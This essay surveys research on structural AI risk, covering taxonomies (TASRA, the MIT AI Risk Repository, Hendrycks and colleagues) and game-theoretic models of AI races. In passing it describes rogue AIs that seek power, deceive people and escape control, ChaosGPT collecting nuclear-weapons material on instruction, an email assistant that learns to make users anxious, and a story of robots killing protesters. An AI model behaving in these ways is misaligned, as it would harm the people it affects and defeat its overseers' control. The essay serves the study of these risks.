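# AI risks that need no goal-directed AI, and their share of published risk estimates

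## What structural risk means and what counts as goal-directed AI

Structural risk from artificial intelligence arises from the incentives and circumstances AI creates for many parties, rather than from one person's malice or one system's malfunction. For example, two rival states might both use AI to find weak points in computer networks. If the technology helps attackers more than defenders, each state has a reason to break into the other's networks before any crisis starts, and to escalate quickly once one does. This makes war more likely even if both governments want only to defend themselves and every program works as its makers intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes this case, known as the cybersecurity dilemma, and the worry that AI could expose hidden nuclear forces and tempt a frightened state to strike first.

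The more familiar accounts of AI catastrophe involve a goal-directed AI, meaning an AI system that selects its behaviour to bring about some outcome. In these accounts, the AI pursues an outcome people would hate, and the result is AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values govern the world. Writers usually class this as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Existential catastrophe could also result from misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm, or from delegation, which is handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle. Delegation involves no ill will and may look sensible each time.

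### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

In 2019 most discussions sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, defined accidents as unintended harmful behaviour of machine learning systems, for instance when designers specify the wrong objective. Misuse included faked videos, automated phishing and drones turned into bombs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, where a person abused the technology or a system went wrong. Remedies then target that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology, punishment for culprits and more careful engineering.

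Their counterexample is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to decide quickly between mobilising fully and not mobilising at all, which helped turn defensive moves and uncertainty into a general war. Nobody misused the railways, and they ran as designed. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the case shows what a structural cause would look like but doesn't prove that the railways were decisive.

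Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking how the risk would change if one party were different. The misuse perspective works well when denying one malicious person access would cut the risk sharply, and the accident perspective works well when a more competent engineer would do so. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same whichever single person behaved better. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking which skier set it off.

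The influence runs in both directions. AI changes the situation people face, as in the cyber case, and the eventual harm need not involve AI. For example, a war that AI made more likely could be fought entirely with conventional weapons. Slower harms can arise in the same way. If AI gives big companies increasing returns to scale, markets drift towards monopoly without anyone breaking a rule.

Existing incentives also shape how people build AI. In early 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's brittle vision software. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly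 thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Regulators and liability law can change such pressures within a country, but no authority exists to do so between countries. A defence official may therefore know that autonomous weapons are accident-prone and still feel bound to field them if an adversary does.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) extends this second line of thought to the companies now building AI. It draws a set of shared organisational mechanisms from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that AI developers face the same ones however capable their systems become. This is an argument by analogy that cannot yet be tested on an AI disaster, since by the paper's own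 account AI development is still in its pre-disaster period.

### A category of risk or a way of looking at risk

As the word "structural" caught on, people began to use it for different things. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone argue that structure is primarily a perspective, which also applies to accidents and misuse because these can have incentives behind them too. So, they conclude, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. One can still ask how important structural causes are to a given risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it.

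They did think the perspective picked out two interesting groups. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash and scenarios in which competent, well-meaning actors hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive. The second is harms whose immediate cause may have nothing to do with AI. For example, cheap machine-written misinformation might erode trust until countries cannot coordinate in a crisis, or AI might speed up biotechnology that then falls into the wrong hands. Both groups deliberately overlap with accidents and misuse.

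In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI researcher David Krueger objected that the Uber engineers had made a decision, probably knowing that it made the cars less safe, and that "accident" was the wrong word for the result. Clarke mostly agreed and went further, now finding the whole exercise of sorting risks into these categories more confusing than helpful. One could call a risk an accident if it was mostly caused by incompetence, misuse if mostly by malice, and structural if mostly by incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means, and when things go wrong the cause is often a mixture of the three.

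Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, strongly objects to sorting existential risks ("x-risks") from AI into accidents and misuse. He argues that "accident" suggests nobody could have foreseen the harm, which excuses developers, and that "misuse" suggests a malicious person intended it. He instead expects reckless deployment by somewhat selfish people who will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. The two categories leave out conduct that falls between them, for which the law has terms such as recklessness and negligence.

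Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the words have the opposite connotations. When a product fails, he wrote, "accident" suggests that someone is to blame, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation did wrong. His example was the 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents and for which they hold Boeing responsible. Krueger conceded that this was a good point about rhetoric but still thought "structural" often described reality better, because talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful.

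I don't think the labels can settle this, and the 737 MAX shows why.

Shah treats the crashes as accidents that someone is to blame for, while Barkett and colleagues use them as an example of structural failure. Both descriptions can be true, since a company can be to blame for decisions it made under pressures that any other management would have faced.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, describes four areas of risk that overlap and do not cover everything: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across most tasks. Misalignment means that the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is a short run of outputs whose harm the AI did not know about. Structural risks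 are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing only one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented them.

The Uber crash does not clearly meet this definition, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have saved the victim. Yet the crash was Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration of how incentives shape AI. The 2025 definition depends on whether one change would have prevented a particular harm, while the 2019 argument is about whether that change would have lowered the general level of risk. Even if an engineer had prevented that crash, the next team could have faced the same pressure.

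A "share" of an AI risk estimate can mean two things. The labelled share is the part of the total that the estimate's author files under a given type of scenario. The counterfactual share is the part that would disappear if one cause were removed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the total risk is 10 per cent, and 6 of those 10 points come from scenarios that require both a reckless race and an AI with hostile aims. Removing either cause removes all 6 points, so they count towards the counterfactual share of each. Counterfactual shares can therefore add up to more than the total, while labelled shares can't if the author files each scenario only once.

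Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", but he warns that structural does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI". An AI race that ends with a rogue machine is structural in his sense, so his claim doesn't show how much risk would remain if no AI pursued goals.

### Two readings of "no goal-directed AI"

"No goal-directed AI" can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, no system has goals that conflict with its operators' goals, though it may pursue goals they gave it. On the strict reading, no system involved chooses its actions by runtime search over outcomes, which means comparing the predicted results of several possible actions while operating.

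A conventional chess engine builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches and plays the move that leads to the best of them. This is plainly runtime search, so the engine fails the strict test, but it passes the weak one because its owner wants it to win. A fixed trading rule, such as "sell if the price falls 5 per cent in a day", compares no options and passes both tests. An obedient software agent told to repair a company's billing system drafts several fixes, predicts what each would do and installs the best. Like the chess engine, it fails the strict test and passes the weak one, though its actions have effects well beyond a game.

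A system can also have a goal without searching for ways to reach it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a tree-searching chess engine with a neural network that proposes a move instantly, its planning implicit in what it learned. The network passes the strict test because it does not search. But the paper defines goal-directedness as a preference between outcomes, so it counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because the AI prefers winning to losing. If the same network were trained on a faulty score that rewards captured pieces, it would pursue something its owner does not want, without any search.

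| System | Passes the weak reading? | Passes the strict reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trading rule | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine with tree search | Yes | No |
| Obedient software agent | Yes | No |
| Network that plays chess instantly | Yes | Yes |
| The same network, trained to capture pieces | No | Yes |

Language models are harder to classify. A model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, according to Bengio and colleagues, but later training on instructions and human feedback typically makes it so. Even without that later training, a model will act as an agent if someone writes a program that puts a goal into its input and carries out its output. A classification based on the model alone can therefore be wrong for a system built around it.

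The weak reading also has an unclear boundary. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, imagined two countries at war, each with a highly capable AI. The generals on each side want their AI to help them win, even if enemies and bystanders die, and between them the two AIs kill everyone. By Byrnes's definitions, neither AI disobeyed and neither side misused its AI. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended this outcome, and that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications. If he is right, whether an AI's goals conflict with its operators' depends on how one interprets what the operators wanted.

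Shah and colleagues hold that examining a model is enough to assess misalignment for given inputs, whereas assessing structural risks requires examining the wider setting in which people deploy it. In Byrnes's war example, an inspector who examined only the models could find both countries' AIs obedient and miss the catastrophe.

### What goal-free designs leave open

Much safety work still focuses on the AI system itself. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often including new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They expect some of their technical work to help anyway, because a regulator can demand more of a model if developers know how to train it to meet a loosely worded standard. Whether technical work helps with structural risks is a more pressing question for proposals whose whole purpose is to avoid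 building AI with dangerous goals. Two of these proposals are detailed enough to examine.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing set of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Developers automate AI research step by step, and the automated research produces systems for particular tasks, such as translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. Together, these services could do anything a single general-purpose agent could do, at a superhuman level, without behaving as one agent with one overall aim. The proposal allows for agents and planners as products with bounded jobs, so it is meant to satisfy only the weak reading, not the strict one.

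Drexler acknowledged that AI services could still empower bad actors or help someone build the dangerous kind of agent. They could disrupt employment, privacy or military security without malice, which he thought raised political and legal questions because both the disruptors and the disrupted may have legitimate interests. They could also harm people while pleasing them, as addictive games and filter bubbles already do. He warned that linked services might start to behave like an agent nobody designed, since there is no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents. He was less worried that people would hand strategic decisions to AI, arguing that competitive pressure gives them little incentive to do so.

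Bengio and colleagues go further and try to remove goals altogether. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain the available data and weights them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. It keeps no memory between questions, and its training aims at a single correct probability for each, so it cannot choose an answer for its effect on the world. Used this way, it would satisfy the strict reading. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires all three of intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of them would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk.

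They make that claim only about loss of control. A user could still ask a Scientist AI for help with a bioweapon or propaganda. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. Their technical defence is a second copy of the system that estimates each answer's chance of causing harm and blocks the answer if that chance exceeds a set threshold. They stress that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks, and call for legislation, regulation and international treaties.

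The cyber rivalry described at the start of this section would continue under both designs. Knowledge of weaknesses in the other side's networks drives it, and an honest question-answering machine could supply that knowledge as well as an agent could. A blocking threshold helps only if the state that runs the system sets it low enough to block its own analysts' questions. Bengio and colleagues say global coordination is the only solution to the race between companies and between countries. They hope that a safer way to get many of AI's benefits would make such coordination easier to reach.

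## How taxonomies of societal-scale AI risk sort harms by who causes them

Some dangers would remain even if AI were built without goals, and reducing them requires knowing whose behaviour would need to change. Critch and Russell (2023) sort AI harms on that basis in *TASRA*. They cover societal-scale harms, such as damage to the whole financial system, and harms to individuals that become widespread enough to count as societal-scale. Most earlier papers on such risks had concentrated on a single misaligned system. Critch and Russell wanted their taxonomy to also cover interactions among many systems and people misusing AI that works as intended.

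### Five questions and six types of harm

The scheme is a decision tree that starts from a harm AI has caused and goes through up to five yes-or-no questions, all about the people who created the AI.

Critch and Russell first ask whether the technology's creators were unified. If no single group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, was mainly accountable for creating it, they call the harm *diffusion of responsibility* (Type 1). In one of their stories, scientists publish an algorithm that answers questions about a person from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and because unemployment predicts property crime, they arrest more unemployed people.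 The algorithm picks up news of the arrests from social media, and the same people's scores get worse. A second Type 1 story describes diffusion of responsibility across the whole economy, through a "production web" of automated companies that trade among themselves.

If one group created the AI but didn't expect it to have a major effect on society, the harm is *bigger than expected* (Type 2). Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that helps people with stress. After a successful six-month trial, its makers release it for free, and over half of people in their twenties come to use it. The bot often advises users to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. In the trial, users got this advice individually, but now whole groups of friends get it at once and take it more seriously. Many leave their jobs or courses together, and unemployment rises.

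Harm is *worse than expected* (Type 3) when the creators expected a large effect but saw no substantial risk in it. The example is an email assistant that drafts replies and privately explains its suggestions. It learns from whether users send its drafts. They send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous, for instance by warning that a friend might take offence, so the assistant gives more such warnings. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious, secretive and easily offended, and the creators wish they had also asked users how they felt.

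Critch and Russell's Type 4, *wilful indifference*, covers harm that a company foresees and doesn't intend, but accepts as a side effect of seeking profit or influence. Their fictional X-corp automatically tests different settings and keeps those that attract more users. These settings make users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, and one arranges an outside audit, but X-corp carries on because nobody can interpret the testing system well enough to prove wrongdoing.

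Harm that the creators intended counts as *criminal weaponization* (Type 5) if they were not acting for a state and *state weaponization* (Type 6) if they were. Critch and Russell thought these cases were easy enough to imagine without full stories. Someone could load a delivery drone with explosives, or alter a therapy program so that it inflicts trauma. States might at first send drones to fight other drones, which could spare soldiers' lives, but the technology for that is close to the technology for killing people in large numbers.

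### What it means for the tree to be exhaustive

Critch and Russell took their method from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have thought of every way a system can fail. The engineer starts from the failure and repeatedly divides the possibilities. If the branches at each step cover every possibility, any failure must fall under one of them. The answers to a yes-or-no question cover every possibility, so every societal-scale harm from AI must belong to one of the six types.

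Critch and Russell also call diffusion of responsibility a hedge, because the later questions assume that creators share expectations and intentions. When several teams build systems for different purposes, they may have no shared intention. Critch and Russell judged an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy incomplete because it assumed a shared intention.

In "TASRA: A Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (2023), Critch and Russell acknowledge that an exhaustive taxonomy can be useless. For example, sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but teach nothing. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests what to do about them.

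Exhaustiveness also doesn't ensure that the questions sort harms sensibly. They concern an AI's creators, but often someone else does the damage. The maker of the delivery drone meant no harm, so the case counts as criminal weaponization only if the person who added the explosives also counts as a creator. In another story, a company generates hate speech to test its filters, the collection leaks, and malicious people use it. Critch and Russell classify this as "bigger than expected", based on what the company had foreseen.

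The order of the tree's questions also affects how harms are classified. A technology with many creators, some of them malicious, goes under diffusion of responsibility because that question comes first. If a forecaster used the tree to divide up a risk estimate, putting the question about malice first would change the shares assigned to different categories.

The tree has no branch for the AI's own goals, which is its biggest gap as a way to separate goal-directed AI from everything else. A rogue AI could come under "worse than expected" if its makers suspected nothing, under wilful indifference if they knew the danger and went ahead, or under diffusion of responsibility if many teams had contributed. Critch added such a branch two years later in a paper with Tsimerman. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that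 kill all or almost all humans, and separates unintentional cases from those in which a state, an institution, an individual or an AI intended to kill.

The "unintentional" branch can still involve goal-directed AI. In Critch and Tsimerman's story for this branch, robots win legal rights, come to dominate the workforce and the electorate, and cover farmland with solar panels. They kill violent protesters as pests, and most other people starve. Nobody planned to exterminate humanity, but machines that vote, trade and fight off opposition are pursuing aims that conflict with human survival.

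### One person or many, one system or many

Critch had already worked on the problem of scattered responsibility with David Krueger, who later criticized the division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) treat the relationship between people and AI as delegation and classify it by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved, always listing the number of people first.

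- Single/single: one person delegates to one AI system.
- Single/multi: one person delegates to several systems.
- Multi/single: several people share one system, as a committee might.
- Multi/multi: several people delegate to several systems, as when passengers ride in self-driving cars from competing makers.

A "person" here can be an institution, provided its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat it as one.

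Most technical safety research up to 2020 dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger argue that this arrangement won't last if the system is powerful. Outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong incentives to reproduce what it does. Critch and Krueger therefore expect that soon after anyone learns to manage one system, many people will have many of them.

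Critch and Krueger illustrate what can go wrong with an example of two groups. Group A's AI manages an online platform for developing machine learning but lacks one important ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that happens to supply that ability. Group A's AI finds and uses the algorithm, and becomes what Critch and Krueger call prepotent, meaning that its effects on the world are at least as large as humanity's have been and that no group of people could stop them. Neither group built the dangerous system alone. Each may have just kept working on its own product, much as countries keep emitting carbon dioxide while the total becomes dangerous.

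Responsibility is hardest to place in this setting because there are many developers and many systems. If one company runs a thousand systems, investigators can ask what that company knew and wanted. If ten governments share one system, they may quarrel about it, but there is still a single machine to inspect and switch off. With many of each, the knowledge needed to foresee the harm may be divided among owners who have reasons to keep their systems private. Asking what "the developers" expected may also be pointless if they never formed a common view. One could still fault Group A for letting its system adopt outside code, or Group B for publishing that code, so responsibility may be shared rather than absent.

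Critch and Krueger argue for preparing in advance, without predicting whether people will manage to coordinate on AI. As an example of success, they cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. They also cite a failure, the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms sent the US stock market plunging within minutes.

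Very little of this depends on AI having goals. Critch and Krueger define an AI system as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not anyone would call it an agent. They also avoid building on "superintelligence", because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments that it would be unstoppable seem to depend on it being close to a rational agent. Their counterexample is a virus that is no cleverer than the large animal it infects but kills it by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. A program that spread by a fixed rule could likewise become unstoppable without searching over possible outcomes, although the analogy doesn't show that anyone could build one that threatened humanity.

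### Four sources and 24 subdomains

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides risks by four causes, which comes closer to isolating goal-directed AI. Malicious use, the intentional cause, covers people who deliberately do harm, from terrorists seeking a pathogen to governments using surveillance to entrench themselves. An AI race, the environmental or structural cause, is competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organizational risks, the accidental cause, arise from complex systems and the institutions running them, for example when a model leaks or safety concerns are suppressed. Rogue AIs, the internal cause, are systems that escape human control by pursuing flawed objectives, changing their goals, seeking power or deceiving people.

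Only "rogue AIs" is defined by what the AI does, but goal-directed systems also appear under other headings. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss ChaosGPT under malicious use. A month after the language model GPT-4 was released, an open-source project turned it into this autonomous agent and instructed it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT collected material on nuclear weapons and posted messages meant to win followers, but it was too limited to do more. Their AI race category includes natural selection among AIs, which could favour selfish systems that eventually displace people.

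The third scheme comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collected entries from published classifications of AI risk in a public database hosted at MIT. The latest version, published in March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The documents include Critch and Russell's tree and the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, so the three schemes are not independent.

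Slattery and colleagues code each risk by its cause, under three headings. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI causes the harm, *intent* is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and *timing* is whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each heading has an "other" option for entries that are mixed or unclear. They started from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which Critch and Russell had faulted for assuming a single intention, and revised it as they found risks that didn't fit.

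They managed to code 1,480 entries this way. AI systems cause the harm in 42 per cent of them, humans in 38 per cent, and the remaining fifth are coded "other". Intentional and unintentional harms account for 35 per cent each. About 62 per cent of the risks arise after deployment, 13 per cent before it, and the rest are unclear or span both. The most common combination is a human causing harm on purpose after deployment, at 18 per cent, followed by an AI causing unintended harm after deployment, at 14 per cent.

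The group in which an AI causes harm intentionally is the closest to goal-directed AI, but it is a poor measure of goal-directedness. It contains roughly 8 to 10 per cent of entries when all timings are added together. "Intentional" can include an AI that people programmed to deceive, and an AI pursuing a badly specified goal might be coded as "unintentional". The coders recorded how each document presented a risk, usually with one person coding each entry, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code the entries the same way.

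Slattery and colleagues also sort the risks by subject into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Readers can use these categories to check a wide range of harms against the weak and strict readings of "no goal-directed AI".

### Which categories need goal-directed AI

In the table below, "yes" means that at least one harm in the category, but not necessarily every harm, could occur while every AI system involved satisfied the reading. An operator's goal here means what the operator wanted, which may differ from the score used to train the system.

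| Scheme and domain | Category | Possible under the weak reading? | Possible under the strict reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Diffusion of responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree | Bigger than expected | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree | Worse than expected | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree | Wilful indifference | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree | Criminal weaponization | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree | State weaponization | Yes | Yes |
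| Four sources | Malicious use | Yes | Yes |
| Four sources | AI race | Yes | Yes |
| Four sources | Organizational risks | Yes | Yes |
| Four sources | Rogue AIs | No | Yes |
| Repository: discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: discrimination and toxicity | Exposure to toxic content | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: discrimination and toxicity | Unequal performance across groups | Yes | Yes |
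| Repository: privacy and security | Loss of privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: privacy and security | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: misinformation | False or misleading information | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: misinformation | Polluted information and loss of shared reality | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: malicious actors | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Yes | Yes |
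| Repository: malicious actors | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: malicious actors | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: socioeconomic and environmental | Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | Yes | Yes |
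| Repository: socioeconomic and environmental | Inequality and worse jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: socioeconomic and environmental | Devaluation of human effort | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: socioeconomic and environmental | Competitive dynamics | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: socioeconomic and environmental | Governance failure | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: socioeconomic and environmental | Environmental harm | Yes | Yes |
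| Repository: AI safety and failures | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | No | Yes |
| Repository: AI safety and failures | Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: AI safety and failures | Lack of capability or robustness | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: AI safety and failures | Lack of transparency | Yes | Yes |
| Repository: AI safety and failures | AI welfare and rights | Unclear | Unclear |
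| Repository: AI safety and failures | Multi-agent risks | Yes | Yes |

Some of the "yes" entries need an argument, but most are easy to justify. A lending formula can discriminate, a data centre can pollute and a chatbot can give wrong medical advice without comparing future outcomes or pursuing goals its owner doesn't share.

Rogue AIs are possible under the strict reading because a system can pursue an unwanted goal without searching, as the chess network trained to capture pieces does. Similarly, the email assistant could have learned from past responses that nervous users send more drafts, without any internal model of the users. Critch and Russell point out that systems trained this way can still control features of their surroundings that they do not directly observe. The assistant satisfies the strict reading but fails the weak one, because its makers never wanted anxious users. The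 "Worse than expected" category still satisfies the weak reading because it includes products that serve their own users well at other people's expense.

X-corp's testing system is harder to classify. It compares the measured results of settings it has already tried, whereas runtime search compares predicted results. But if it uses those measurements to forecast which setting will bring in the most users next, it is doing almost the same thing as runtime search. The wilful indifference category doesn't depend on this case, since a company could knowingly profit from a biased formula that never changes.

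Malicious use reveals a problem with the weak reading. ChaosGPT's operator gave it its goal, so a far more capable version that obediently destroyed humanity would still count as "no goal-directed AI". The strict reading would exclude such an agent if it planned its actions by comparing outcomes. It would not exclude a model that only answers a terrorist's questions, so malicious use can still occur without goal-directed AI in the strict sense. That model would also count as having dangerous capabilities.

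Some multi-agent risks, such as sophisticated collusion, may well require agents with plans. But Slattery and colleagues also include cascading failures, which can happen when fixed trading rules set one another off. Whether AI welfare risks require goals is also unclear, because it depends on what harms an AI. If an AI can suffer without wanting anything, the harm needs no goals. If mistreating an AI means frustrating its wishes, its goals already conflict with those of the people responsible. Nobody knows which systems, if any, can be harmed in either way.

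Of the 34 categories, 31 can occur under both readings, and only two clearly fail the weak one. The literature therefore describes many harms that need no goal-directed AI, but the test is lenient. "AI race" passes because a race could lead a company to release faulty software, even though the part of that category in which selfish AIs displace humanity fails the weak reading. The versions of a category that pass may be much less severe than those that fail.

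The count also depends on how finely authors divide their subject. The Repository has six subdomains for socioeconomic and environmental harm and one for AI pursuing its own goals. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss proxy gaming (exploiting a flawed objective), goal drift, power-seeking and deception separately, and giving each its own row would change the tally even though the risks stayed the same. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new documents added about 600 categories in April 2025, and another nine added only about 200 that December.

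These numbers don't measure how likely or severe the risks are, which Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture. The two categories that fail the weak reading could account for nearly all the probability of an existential catastrophe or hardly any, and the table would look the same. Estimating severity requires a separate study, such as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's 2026 Delphi survey of experts, which uses the Repository's categories.

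## How competition leads firms and states to take risks nobody wants

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The Manhattan Project team calculated that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. They went ahead partly because the US government did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the case to show how a race can make people accept a danger that could kill them too. Competition over AI could similarly cause a catastrophe if developers skimp on safety to finish first. It could also cause one if nuclear-armed states come to fear that waiting in a crisis means being struck first.

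### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a simple model that several later papers extend. In it, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

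A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the trailing team can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). So it has no reason to overtake as long as

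s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its lead. It therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap and e is the enmity, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The trailing team could win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than losing, which has an expected payoff of 0.2. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. The trailing team builds nothing in either case, but its willingness to reduce safety determines how careful the leader can be.

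Both teams would prefer a safer race. With an enmity of 0.5, if both took every precaution, the leader would still win. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the trailing team's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the trailing team could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. So the leader has little reason to trust a promise of full safety unless something stops the trailing team from breaking it.

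### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out formulas for the average risk, given the number of teams and what they know. The table applies these formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity | Number of teams | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
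|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case shown here, but it can lower the risk when capability matters much more than skimping on safety. For example, it cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent if capabilities range from 0 to 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

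The surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would determine whether they win. Once teams can compare their capabilities, two that see they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners.

That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. In their model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information, except when even small leads are close to decisive.

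*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before learning how to limit its dangers. A trailing state takes this risk when it is highly hostile to the leader and still close enough to have a chance of winning. The shared risk then falls if it catches up. A trailing state that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back until it catches up, so a closer race can be either safer or more dangerous.

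Stafford and his co-authors also describe risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. For example, if better testing halved the chance that each autonomous weapon malfunctions, and states therefore fielded three times as many, the expected number of malfunctions would rise by half.

### Whether a shared disaster would restrain the racers

Companies may keep racing despite a large danger, even though nobody profits from a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why. In standard investment theory, a company has more reason to wait when a mistake would be costly, but when a disaster would hit every competitor, waiting doesn't protect a company from its rival's mistakes.

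Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they joined the race, so they may as well try to win.

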